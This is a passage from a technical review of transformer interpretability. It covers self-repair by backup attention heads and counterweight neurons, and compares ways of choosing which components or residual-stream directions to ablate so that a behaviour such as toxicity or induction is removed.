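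A behavior can also survive because removing a component that promotes it weakens the components that oppose it. In the earlier example, a head adds 5 to an insult's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 4. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 1. Rushing and Nanda call the subtraction erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure, and they found that a few neurons often account for much of the anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the strongest repairing neuron in the final layer restored 10 percent of one head's contribution in over 40 percent of cases. But the neurons differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 percent of the tokens where repair was greatest, so removing a few neurons along with the head wouldn't prevent this kind of repair.

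Attention heads can also perform a kind of erasure. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small that reduces careless copying. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has already appeared. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love", and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely. If the components that predicted the copy are removed, the head has nothing to suppress and stops lowering the logit for "love".

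In the Mary and John task, this head and a similar one in layer 11 counteract the name movers. McDougall and colleagues found that the two account for 39 percent of the self-repair after the name movers are ablated. When the name movers copy a name, the suppressing heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less. When the name movers are ablated, the suppressing heads suppress less and the backup heads start copying. The suppressing heads also compensate for each other, since ablating the one in layer 10 often leads the one in layer 11 to suppress more.

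Researchers have proposed two explanations for why training produces backups that the intact model never needs. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components, which would favor models that still work without them. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer corrects errors remaining in the prediction carried by the residual stream. If an early head doesn't move the name, the signal that a name needs moving remains in the stream, and a later head acts on it. As evidence, they note that the backup heads also move names in ordinary text, and that these heads start doing so in the task when given the same stream input as the name movers. As counterevidence, they note that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to benefit from self-repair, though this is only an informal observation. If it holds, GPT-2 Medium probably kept its induction through redundancy,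 because other induction heads were already active.

### A reaction or a standing balance?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation after all, and that it is present before anyone ablates anything. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of simply removing these neurons, the experimenters set them to a range of values and measured how later components responded. They describe each value *v* by its dose:

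λ = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

Each statement has a partner that differs only in having the opposite truth value. Here *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its information about truth, and −1 gives it its activation on the partner. Familiar ablations can produce any dose. If a neuron has activation 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2. This is well past −1, the dose that matches the false statement, so the ablation sends a misleading signal as well as removing a correct one.

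Between −1 and 1, a later component's contribution to the correct verdict is close to a straight line:

contribution = own part + γλ

A counterweight is a component that opposes the core neurons, so its slope γ is negative. For example, a neuron with an own part of 1 and a slope of −2 contributes −1 in the intact model, +1 once the core information is gone, and +3 when the core signal is reversed. The neuron follows the same rule throughout, although its change of sign would look like a switch in role that restores the verdict. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the response to doses in between fairly well. These proportions may not hold in general, because all the components were chosen for their links to words about truth and falsity, and the main experiments covered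 a single task.

Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation in the cases they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate suggests. However, the two studies used different interventions. Rushing and Nanda removed whole heads, which usually shortens the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues gave neurons the values they take on an opposite statement, which doesn't necessarily shorten it.

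The dispute matters to an engineer because a counterweight opposes the behavior in the intact model, but opposes it less and may begin to support it after the main components are gone. Any sensible ranking of components by how much they contribute to the behavior in the intact model would put the counterweight last, and the engineer might even try to preserve it.

### Measuring importance before and after a removal

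In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to the Mary and John task to measure how the work shifts between heads. They set the three name movers' outputs to zero and calculated how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin.

| Direct contribution to the margin | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
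| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The margin barely moved even though nearly all of it had come from the three removed heads. The backups gained 1.11 and the other 133 heads gained 1.16, so the documented backups account for only about half of the heads' total gain. The other 133 include the two suppressing heads studied by McDougall and colleagues. The groups don't add up exactly to the margin because the MLP layers and the token itself also contribute.

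To confirm that the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their original outputs, which reduced the margin by another 0.57. They also removed different groups of heads outright.

| Heads removed | Sum of the drops when removed singly | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
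| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times the damage expected from their separate effects. For random groups of the same size, the actual and expected damage were about equal. Even with all eleven removed, about half of the margin remained, and the model still ranked the correct name higher in 71 percent of prompts.

Gong and colleagues propose a score for finding backups when nobody has documented them. It requires a known set of primary components, here the name movers, and gives every other component *u* the value

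growth(*u*) = effect of ablating *u* with the primaries removed − effect of ablating *u* in the intact model

The effect is the variance of the changes in all the logits, with each token weighted by its original probability, and computing it requires no labeled answers. A backup has a small effect before the removal and a large one after it, so its growth is high. A component that matters equally before and after the removal has zero growth, including one that never matters.

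They also prove that some backups are impossible to find by examining components one at a time in the intact model. Suppose a model's logits are

logits = everything else + [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*] × *w*

where *w* is a push toward some word, *q* is 1 when the primaries are present and 0 when they are missing, and *b* is the activation of a backup. A third component, *n*, appears nowhere in the formula. Let *b* and *n* both have activation 1. In the intact model *q* is 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever *b* does. Ablating *b* changes nothing, and neither does adjusting it slightly, so its gradient is zero. The same is true of *n*. The two components have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects, and any formula that uses only those quantities has to give them the same score. Remove the primaries, and *b* supplies the entire push while *n* still does nothing. Ablating *b* now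 loses the word.

Real backups are rarely this well hidden, and the eight backup heads contributed 0.57 to the margin from the start. Gong and colleagues therefore tested how well different scores separate these eight from the other 133 candidate heads. They used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

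| Score used to rank the heads | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect, intact model | 0.603 |
| AtP\*, a gradient-based estimate, intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect, name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in ablation effect | 0.941 |
| Growth in AtP\* | 0.938 |
| Activity correlated with the name movers', intact model | 0.93 |

The comparison between the two states clearly matters more than the method of measuring importance, but it has to start from the right primaries. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When they removed the 16 best-matching sets and computed growth, the AUC averaged only 0.40. Holding the LayerNorm rescaling fixed raised the AUC to 0.983, so rescaling was obscuring the backups, not producing the result.

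The ranking is still less precise than 0.941 might suggest, because only four of the eight backups were in its top eight. The last row of the table also shows a limit of the proof, which doesn't cover scores that compare components with each other. Heads that are active together with the name movers are often their backups. Correlated activity finds them partly because all eight backups are in the last three layers. Among heads in those layers, it scored 0.776 and growth scored 0.909.

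An experiment by Gong and colleagues bears on the argument of Ahmad and colleagues. Reducing the name movers' output by 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent increased the backups' output by 3.8, 7.7, 11.4 and 15.0 percent. This growth is almost linear, as expected from a standing balance. However, the figures are averages, and many heads switching on at different points could produce the same pattern.

Outside this task, the evidence for the growth score is weaker. Gong and colleagues tested whether it predicts which heads compensate when four kinds of primary heads are removed, using three prompt formats for each kind. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.123. It was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads and close to zero for heads that detect repeated words.

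They also removed four induction heads from each of eight other models, together with the ten heads that scored highest on growth. This damaged induction more than removing the same four heads with ten random ones, in all eight models, and 6.7 times as much on average. Choosing the ten heads by AtP\* in the intact model worked just as well, averaging 6.9 times the damage of the random choice. We would expect this if induction survives mainly through redundancy, because redundant heads can be detected before any are removed.

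### Finding the backups or stopping the behavior

The heads that take over are not necessarily the best ones to remove next. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and eight more heads chosen in different ways.

| Eight heads removed with the name movers | Prompts answered correctly | Change in predictions on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 71.4% | 0.09 |
| Highest growth | 77.9% | 0.14 |
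| Next eight by growth | 55.2% | 0.86 |
| Highest AtP\* in the intact model | 18.0% | 0.47 |

They aimed to reproduce the effect of removing the documented backups, and the growth score did well by that standard. An engineer who wants to stop the behavior would prefer the last row, where the model usually chose the wrong name, though this harmed performance on unrelated text more. None of those eight heads is a documented backup.

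AtP\* tends to favor earlier layers, which probably explains its success. Name movers and backups both depend on earlier heads for information about which name to copy. These earlier heads include the S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name. *Interpretability in the Wild* identified four of them. In Gong and colleagues' experiments, removing the S-inhibition heads lowered the margin by 1.31, as much as removing all eleven name movers and backups.

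Targeting the S-inhibition heads is close to the strategy of network dismantling, since a bottleneck upstream of many parallel routes is a better target than the routes themselves. But finding this bottleneck took ablations and knowledge of the task, and the S-inhibition heads look no different from others in the full wiring diagram.

### What a ranking of the intact network misses

The non-identifiability proof limits what centrality measures can distinguish. In the example above, ablating *b* in the intact model changes nothing, so *b* has no outgoing edges in an intervention graph and looks exactly like *n*. Degree, betweenness and collective influence use only the edges, so they would give the two components the same score.

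Graphs built in other ways can contain some of the missing information. An activation graph might link backups to the name movers because they are active together. A graph built from weights could also help, since Ahmad and colleagues found that the alignment between a core neuron's output and a later component's input predicted the strength of their coupling, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But the alignment doesn't show the sign of the coupling, so it can't distinguish a component that will compensate for a loss from one that will fail along with its source. Even if an edge is present, a centrality score adds it to all the others, so the score doesn't show which component can replace which.

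Recalculating the ranking after each removal doesn't help if the graph stays the same. Deleting a node from a fixed graph can't raise any other node's degree, whereas removing the name movers made the backups more important. Betweenness can rise when paths reroute, but only along edges already in the graph. In Gong and colleagues' comparison, measuring ablation effects again after the removal raised the AUC from 0.603 to 0.758. The rest of the improvement came from subtracting the original effects, which matters for identifying backups but not for choosing the next cut, because a component that strongly supports the behavior is worth removing whether its role is old or new.

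In some network science models, the remaining nodes also respond to a loss, but their response usually causes further failures. Suppose three power lines each carry 40 units and can carry at most 50. If one fails, the other two have to carry 60 each, so they fail as well. Because of such cascades, breaking the network takes fewer removals than a static map suggests, whereas self-repair means it takes more.

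McGrath and colleagues had expected that ablating important parts of a language model might set off cascading failures. Copying a name doesn't overload an attention head, since the head computes an output at every position anyway. But damage can still spread if later components receive inputs they can't use. Ablating early layers of the Chinchilla model greatly reduced the answer's logit, even though those layers contributed almost nothing to it directly. A cut in the early layers is therefore harder for the model to repair, but it is also more likely to disrupt other abilities.

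### Recovery through further training

Self-repair happens within a single forward pass and leaves the weights unchanged, so it can compensate for only limited damage. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) reports that language models specialized for one task nearly failed after losing the 5 percent of neurons most specific to that task. At about 10 percent, they failed completely and often produced meaningless text. When the experimenters removed neurons associated with other material, accuracy declined gradually and did not collapse even at 35 percent.

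Further training can change the weights and bring an ability back. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes a model damaged by training on corrupted examples of a task that involves choosing a larger number. One attention head in layer 9 dropped out of the circuit. After three passes through the original, correct examples, the model could perform the task again, and the same head had returned to its old role. The head had stayed in the model, so training only had to restore its function.

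An ability can also leave traces that make it easier to relearn. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that learned German, switched to another language and then returned to German. They reached 70 percent accuracy in 12.8 percent fewer training steps than models whose first language had been English. Removing the earliest layers eliminated this advantage, which suggests that cutting components can erase traces that remain after forgetting.

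In both of these recoveries, training had caused the damage and every component was still in place. A permanently removed head can't resume its role, so other components would have to learn it. They might learn it faster if they already do part of the work, as the backup name movers do. To test whether a cut lasts through further training, researchers would therefore need to keep the removed components disabled throughout and compare how quickly the behavior returns with how quickly it appears in a model that never had it.

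## Is it better to choose the whole cut at once than to rank components?

Suppose a behavior has a score of 10, with 6 points from component A, 3 from C and 1 from D. A backup component, B, contributes 5 points, but only when A is ablated. Ablating A alone lowers the score by 1 point, because B replaces 5 of A's 6 points. Ablating C alone lowers it by 3, D by 1 and B by 0.

An engineer who can remove two components and ranks them by how many points each removal takes away will remove C first and then either A or D, which are tied. Either pair takes away 4 points in total. Measuring again after removing C doesn't help, because removing A or D still takes away 1 point and removing B still takes away none. Removing A and B together would take away 6 points, but neither looks like a good first choice.

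The engineer could also work backward by ablating all four components, then at each step putting back the one that restores the fewest points. D goes back first, then C, which leaves A and B ablated.

| Removals allowed | Points removed by ranking once | By ranking again after each removal | By working backward | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 or 9 | 9 | 9 |

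With three removals, ranking again gives 9 points if the engineer breaks the tie by removing A, because removing B then gives 5. It gives only 5 points in total if the engineer removes D instead. Working backward fails when only one removal is allowed, because it keeps both A and B removed until the limit forces it to restore one of them.

Ranking components by direct contribution, and recalculating after each removal, would also find the pair, because A contributes the most at first and B contributes the most once A is gone. But that rule would overlook components that matter because later ones depend on them, such as the S-inhibition heads in the Mary and John task.

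### When one removal at a time is enough

A greedy method removes the most damaging component at each step. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that this achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible result under two conditions. Removals must have diminishing returns, meaning that a removal never does more damage after other removals than it would have done before them, and no removal can strengthen the behavior.

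The proof compares the greedy choice with the best set of *k* components. Call the damage that the greedy choice still lacks the gap. With diminishing returns, the costs of the best set's members, measured one at a time, add up to at least the gap, so at least one member closes a *k*-th of it. The greedy choice does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most a share 1 − 1/*k* of the gap, and after *k* steps the remaining share is at most

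(1 − 1/*k*)^*k*

This is 25 percent for two removals and approaches 37 percent for many.

In the example, the guarantee for two removals would be 4.5 of the 6 points, but greedy selection gets only 4. The proof fails at the first step because ablating A or B alone reduces the score by 1 or 0 points, respectively, while ablating both reduces it by 6. With a stronger backup, there is no lower limit on the share of the possible reduction that greedy selection achieves. If A supplied 100 points and B could replace all of them, ablating either alone would have no effect, so greedy selection would remove C and D and get 4 of a possible 100 points.

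Real heads can behave like A and B, as in the 1.9-fold excess damage that Gong and colleagues measured. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) found a similar factor in a model with 51 million parameters that had learned to recall a code word from earlier in a text. Ablating four first-layer heads one at a time lowered accuracy by 0.01, 0.04, 0.07 and 0.25, a sum of 0.37. Ablating all four together lowered it by 0.69, from 0.84 to 0.15.

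There are about 10¹⁶ ways to choose 11 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, so testing every set would take roughly 300,000 years at a thousand tests per second. Ranking the heads once takes 144 tests, ranking them again after each removal takes 1,529, and working backward from a fully ablated model takes 10,374. Testing every pair takes 10,296 but can miss a head with two backups.

### Which components depend on one another?

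Of the three logic gates Chen and colleagues describe, only the OR gate violates diminishing returns, because the behavior continues until the last input is removed.

Ordinary ablation starts from a working model and corrupts one component, so it misses OR gates, where another input can still produce the output. The reverse test starts from a run on a corrupted prompt that lacks the decisive information, and restores one component's output from the original prompt. Restoring any input of an OR gate brings back the gate's output, so this test detects every input. It misses AND gates, because restoring one input isn't enough.

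Chen and colleagues added the reverse test to three search methods and compared the resulting circuits with the usual ones on three tasks in GPT-2 Small. At equal sizes, from 100 to 5,000 connections, removing the circuits found with both tests did more damage than removing the usual ones. The difference was largest for a gradient-based ranking, which scores each connection while all the others are intact and so misses OR gates entirely. The OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function in nearby layers, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. An engineer who finds one head in such a group can look for the others nearby.

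Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure how far the two tests disagree about a component:

interaction = loss from corrupting it − gain from restoring it

Corrupting A lowers the score by 1 point and restoring it raises the score by 6, so the interaction is −5. Both tests were run on all 144 heads with 1,000 pairs of prompts from the Mary and John task. Restoring one name mover raised the score by 2.58, more than restoring any other head, but corrupting it lowered the score by only 0.29, so it ranked first by restoration and twelfth by corruption. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th by restoration but between 15th and 128th by corruption.

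Ranking by restoration also misses relevant heads. Nine heads detect the repeated name or help locate it. All nine are in the top 26 by corruption, but only one is by restoration, because their output is of little use unless other heads are also working normally.

Restoration can also miss a backup, depending on why the backup contributes nothing in the intact model. If B always writes its 5 points but a later component doesn't use them while A is active, restoring B's output brings back 5 points. But if B writes only once A is gone, its recorded output is empty and restoring it brings back nothing. One backup head fits the second case. Its interaction was only −0.07, but the damage from ablating it rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were gone. Three other documented backups had about the same effect with or without the name movers, so something else must hide their importance. The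 only way to distinguish such cases is to ablate heads together, and a set of 11 heads has 2,036 possible interactions among two or more of its members.

Some groups do show diminishing returns. In all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that locate the repeated name, ablating one head reduced the effect of ablating the other. A greedy search should therefore do better on this chain of heads than on the name movers and their backups.

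The second condition for the guarantee also fails. Corrupting the 26 heads of the documented circuit lowered the margin between the two names by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the margin when the circuit is intact but lower it when the circuit is corrupted. A larger cut can therefore be less effective than a smaller one. Working backward from a fully ablated model is also risky, because in the first measurements many heads have the opposite effect from the one they have in the intact model.

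How large the interactions are depends partly on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

interaction = δ_Mᵀ *H* δ_B

where δ_M is the change in the component's output, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it through the residual stream, and *H* is the average curvature of the rest of the model. If later layers simply add the two changes, the curvature is zero and both tests agree. In GPT-2 Small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, but 0.51 on the Mary and John task with unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation on that task was 0.15. Toxic and harmless prompts usually differ in far more than one word, so rankings for toxicity probably suffer from large interactions.

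Benchmarks can hide the problem. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no interaction between components in 99 of 129 such models.

Single ablations can also mislead when no component reacts to the loss of another. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that copying in any one component's output from another prompt can flip a decision even when deleting any one component does not. Suppose the model answers "no" when its score is negative and "yes" when it is positive. The score starts at 0.5, and each of two heads subtracts 1, for a total of −1.5. On a second prompt, each head adds 2. Copying one head's output from the second prompt gives 0.5 − 1 + 2 = 1.5, so the answer becomes "yes". Deleting one head gives −0.5, which is still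 "no". Deleting both gives 0.5, which flips the answer to "yes".

### Learning a cut

Instead of testing components one by one, an optimizer can adjust all of them together. The earliest direct attempt to learn a cut in a language model appears to be the toxicity experiment by Li and colleagues. They gave each of the 11,611 connections in GPT-2 Small a weight *w*, and the component at the receiving end gets

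*w* × original output + (1 − *w*) × replacement

All the weights, together called a mask, start at 1, which leaves the model unchanged. Gradient descent then minimizes

loss on ordinary text − α × loss on toxic posts + λ × penalty for ablated connections

where α sets the importance of making toxic text hard to predict and λ sets the price of each ablation. At the end, a threshold turns each weight into a decision to keep or ablate the connection.

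Li and colleagues raised λ during training because this encouraged the mask to find a set that removes the behavior first and then reduce its size. The four-component example shows why the order matters. With a weight for each component, the score is

6*a* + 3*c* + *d* + 5*b*(1 − *a*)

At the start, the slopes for A, B, C and D are 1, 0, 3 and 1, the same as the effects of ablating each one alone, so the optimizer doesn't change B's weight. But once *a* has fallen to 0.5, B's slope is 2.5, and A's slope climbs toward 6 as *b* falls. If the penalty for each removal is 2 points from the start, only C's slope is steep enough for its weight to move. If the penalty starts at 0.5 and later rises to 2, all four weights fall to zero, and then D's weight rises again, which leaves A, B and C removed, the best set of three.

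The resulting cuts of 12 and 84 connections did little harm to the model's performance on ordinary text but removed far less toxicity than fine-tuning did. The 12-connection cut outperformed task arithmetic, which fine-tunes a copy of the model to produce toxic text and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Average toxicity was 0.328 with the cut and 0.351 with task arithmetic, which also raised the loss on ordinary text about ten times as much as the cut did.

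However, the optimizer was supposed to increase the loss on toxic posts, and it made little progress. The loss rose only from 4.954 to 5.027 with the 12-connection cut and fell to 4.895 with the 84-connection cut. Replies became less toxic even though the model could predict toxic posts about as well as before. Li and colleagues also didn't compare their cuts with 12 or 84 connections chosen by ranking, so we can't tell from this experiment whether choosing them jointly was better.

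The method came much closer to a complete cut in a simpler network. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier with a single hidden layer to recognize handwritten digits, then used 30 examples to learn a cut that would stop it from recognizing the digit 3. Ablating 400 of about 38,000 connections reduced accuracy on unseen 3s from nearly perfect to 21 percent, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99 to 97 percent. The penalty in this experiment grew with the square root of 1 − *w*, so ablating two connections halfway incurred 1.41 times the penalty of ablating one completely. This pushed the weights toward 0 or 1 and made the final rounding less disruptive.

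### Masks for larger models

Later researchers learned masks over attention heads in models with billions of parameters, though for behaviors other than toxicity. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, studied contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favor any word that has appeared in the prompt. For example, "Japan is in Asia" makes Llama-3.1-8B more likely to place Greece in Asia. They found that 3 to 10 percent of the attention heads were involved, and that setting these heads to zero greatly reduced the effect.

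Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the method to whole sentences and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their objective penalizes a mask when the model assigns a higher probability to the distracting sentence than to its own answer, when the model's predictions differ from those it makes without the distraction, and when the mask switches off many heads. They trained a separate mask for each of 16 kinds of fact, such as which country a city is in. They then formed a shared set of the heads that at least half of the masks switched off, which was 2 to 4 percent of all heads. In the table, entrainment is the average increase in the log-probability of each token in the distracting sentence.

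| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Change in accuracy without distraction | Change in accuracy with distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | – | – |
| Random, same number as shared set | 2.01 | −4.1 points | −1.8 points |
| Separate mask for each kind of fact | 0.05 | −6.8 points | +1.4 points |
| Shared set | 1.11 | −2.3 points | +3.8 points |

The separate masks nearly eliminated entrainment, but in the base version of Gemma-2-9B they also reduced accuracy without a distraction from 61.5 to 39.9 percent. The shared set removed only about half of the entrainment, but it did less harm than a random set of the same size and helped the models more when there was a distraction. The random sets match only the shared set in size, so the study doesn't show how much of the separate masks' effect comes from the number of heads they switch off. It also doesn't include a ranked set.

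Another approach fixes the number of removals in advance, as when vaccine is in limited supply. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) examines whether models report where experimenters changed the models' internal activity. It uses a mask to select a fixed number of attention heads jointly, either to make such reports more likely or to suppress them. The selected heads are 2.8 to 4.2 percent of all heads in Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

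*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) compared a learned mask with a greedy search and a gradient-based ranking on the opposite task, finding the connections that keep a behavior going. On a varied version of the Mary and John task, the next-best method needed 2.65 times as many connections as the mask to reproduce the model's output equally well. The mask also worked on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million connections. The greedy search would be impractically slow at that size because it tests each connection in turn.

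A mask trained to preserve a behavior is unsuitable for choosing where to cut it. Keeping one input of each OR gate is enough to preserve the behavior, and any penalty on size favors dropping the others, but a cut has to include all of them. Chen and colleagues found that the input such a mask keeps depends on its random starting values, so separate runs give different circuits. Joint optimization therefore helps in choosing a cut only if the objective rewards removing the behavior, as it does in the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Liu and Chu.

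### How many components have to go?

The number varies even for the same behavior in models of similar size. Xu tested induction on 2,000 sequences of mostly random tokens, ranked the heads by how strongly they attended to the token they should copy, and ablated all heads above a threshold.

| Model | Heads ablated | Correct answers out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0 | 81 |
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 5 |
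| Pythia 1B | 6 | 1 |
| Pythia 1B | 11 | 0 |
| OLMo 1B | 0 | 20 |
| OLMo 1B | 2 | 1 |

Xu concludes that OLMo relies on two highly specialized heads, while Pythia spreads induction over at least six. But the counts of correct answers are too small to support exact numbers of heads. Removing 11 heads from Pythia instead of 6 changed the count by only one, and OLMo gave only 20 correct answers before any heads were removed.

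In the controls, removing 11 random heads from the same layers of Pythia 1B raised the success rate from 4 percent to an average of 8 percent over eight trials, and to 36 percent in one further trial. The intact model can apparently copy much better than its score suggests, so a score of zero after a cut may not mean the ability is gone.

A list of heads also may not carry over to the same model trained from a different random seed. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model with six different seeds. In one version, recalling the code word depended almost entirely on the four first-layer heads. Another version relied on those heads and on heads in the last two layers. Removing the late heads cut its accuracy from 0.53 to 0.27 but had almost no effect on the first version.

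Sometimes a simple ranking is enough. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a gradient-based method to rank connections on a task that depends on whether a word refers to something living. In Qwen 3 4B, ablating the top 20 reduced faithfulness, a measure of how much of the behavior remains, to 0.015, so any backups the model had did not preserve the behavior. Ablating any of the later groups of 20 in the ranking left faithfulness at 0.583 or higher, and ablating any of 100 random groups from the remaining ranked connections left it at 0.749 or higher. None of these groups included a top-20 connection, so a smaller set that mixes top-20 and lower-ranked connections might work equally well.

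*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a case where testing connections individually would have missed most of the cut. Its method trains models further so that a behavior depends on a smaller circuit. On the Mary and John task, ablating the whole circuit reduced accuracy to 0.52, compared with 0.98 after ablating the same number of random connections. Only 15 percent of the circuit's connections mattered individually, and none did before the extra training.

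Ranking works when each important component has a visible effect of its own, or when its redundant partners share a recognizable trait, as induction heads do. It fails when a component's importance appears only after others are gone. To tell which case applies, an engineer can ablate the top components separately and then together. If the joint damage is much larger than the sum of the separate damages, as it was for Xu's four heads, there are probably backups, and a joint search is worth the effort.

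### What dismantling can add to a learned mask

Training a mask to remove a behavior already uses several ideas from network dismantling. The objective scores the whole set of removed components, and each gradient step is computed on the partly ablated model, so the components' effects are recalculated as the cut changes. A rising penalty on removals also restores some components, but this happens while the mask weights are still fractions, so rounding them afterward can leave unnecessary removals in the final set.

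The step that Braunstein and colleagues use after dismantling a network could correct this. An engineer would ablate the finished set, test restoring each member on its own, and put back the one that revives the least of the unwanted behavior, then repeat this for as long as the cut still works. For the 84-connection cut, the first round would take 84 tests. This method handles both AND and OR gates correctly, because all but one of an AND gate's inputs can return without reviving the behavior, while restoring any input to an OR gate revives it, so they all stay out. Starting from a finished cut also avoids the misleading measurements that come from a fully ablated model.

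Nobody appears to have measured how many removals this step would save in a learned cut for a transformer, but *Circuit Condensation* suggests that circuits found with masks can be made smaller. In five of the seven Mary and John task circuits that were small enough to test every subset, a smaller subset worked as well as the full circuit.

In Braunstein and colleagues' dismantling experiments, the nodes that appeared most often in good solutions made a worse set than any one of those solutions. Liu and Chu chose their shared set by a similar vote, and it removed much less entrainment than the separate masks, although it had to work for all 16 kinds of fact. For a single behavior, it is probably safer to train several masks from different starting points and keep the best complete set rather than combine them.

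## Is it better to cut directions in the residual stream than components?

After an engineer removes one head, a backup head can undo the cut by writing the missing signal into the residual stream. Every component that uses the signal has to read it from that stream, so if the signal always travels along the same few directions, the engineer can erase those directions without knowing which heads write to them.

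### What projection keeps and removes

Let V be a matrix whose columns are the directions to erase, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. Projection replaces the stream vector *x* with

*x* − VVᵀ*x*

Here Vᵀ*x* measures how far *x* extends along each direction, and VVᵀ*x* is the part of *x* that lies along them.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions. Several heads together write an insult signal of strength 5 along *v* = (0.6, 0.8), and another component writes the topic of the sentence with strength 2 along *u* = (1, 0). The stream is then 5*v* + 2*u* = (5, 4). Its dot product with *v* is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2, so projecting out *v* subtracts 6.2*v* = (3.72, 4.96) and leaves (1.28, −0.96).

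The cut removes the insult signal completely, regardless of its strength or how many heads wrote it. A backup component that starts writing along *v* can't restore it. The cut also weakens the topic signal, because *u* is not perpendicular to *v*. A component that reads along *u* now gets 1.28 from the topic signal instead of 2. This is a loss of 36 percent, the square of the cosine between the two directions. In GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, the average loss for a signal in a random direction would be 0.13 percent.

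Projecting out *v* leaves anything perpendicular to it unchanged, including an insult signal that a backup writes along (0.8, −0.6). Projection at one layer also doesn't remove what later layers write, so they can put the signal back. The usual remedy is to repeat the projection at every layer.

### Two directions that induction depends on

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* tests this kind of cut on induction. It first scores each direction *v* by how strongly the whole model uses it:

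score(*v*) = Σ ‖Xᵀ*v*‖² / ‖X‖²

The sum runs over the query, key, value and output matrices of every head, the token and position embedding matrices, and the unembedding. Dividing by ‖X‖² makes each matrix count equally. The score resembles a weighted degree for directions instead of nodes. The method keeps the ten perpendicular directions that score highest.

From these ten directions, the experiment picked the two that align most with position signals relative to token signals. Induction needs positions to find the token to copy, whereas directions that carry token content matter to almost every prediction. GPT-2 has a matrix of position vectors to compare with, but Pythia doesn't, so the experiment estimated one by averaging the middle-layer stream at each position over 32 sequences of random tokens. It then projected the plane spanned by the two directions out of the stream at the input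 of every layer and before the unembedding.

| Model | Induction removed | Added loss on ordinary text, in nats | Induction removed by a random plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 1.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 0.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8% | 8.1 | 3.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 0.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 0.2% |

Cutting random planes added at most 0.2 nats to the loss. A nat is the unit of loss when we compute it with natural logarithms, and each added nat divides the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token by 2.72. The least damaging cut in the table added 1.3 nats, which divides that probability by about 4. The most damaging, in Pythia-2.8B, added 9.7 nats, which divides it by about 16,000. That increase alone is nearly as large as the 10.8-nat loss from guessing uniformly among 50,000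 tokens, roughly the size of Pythia's vocabulary.

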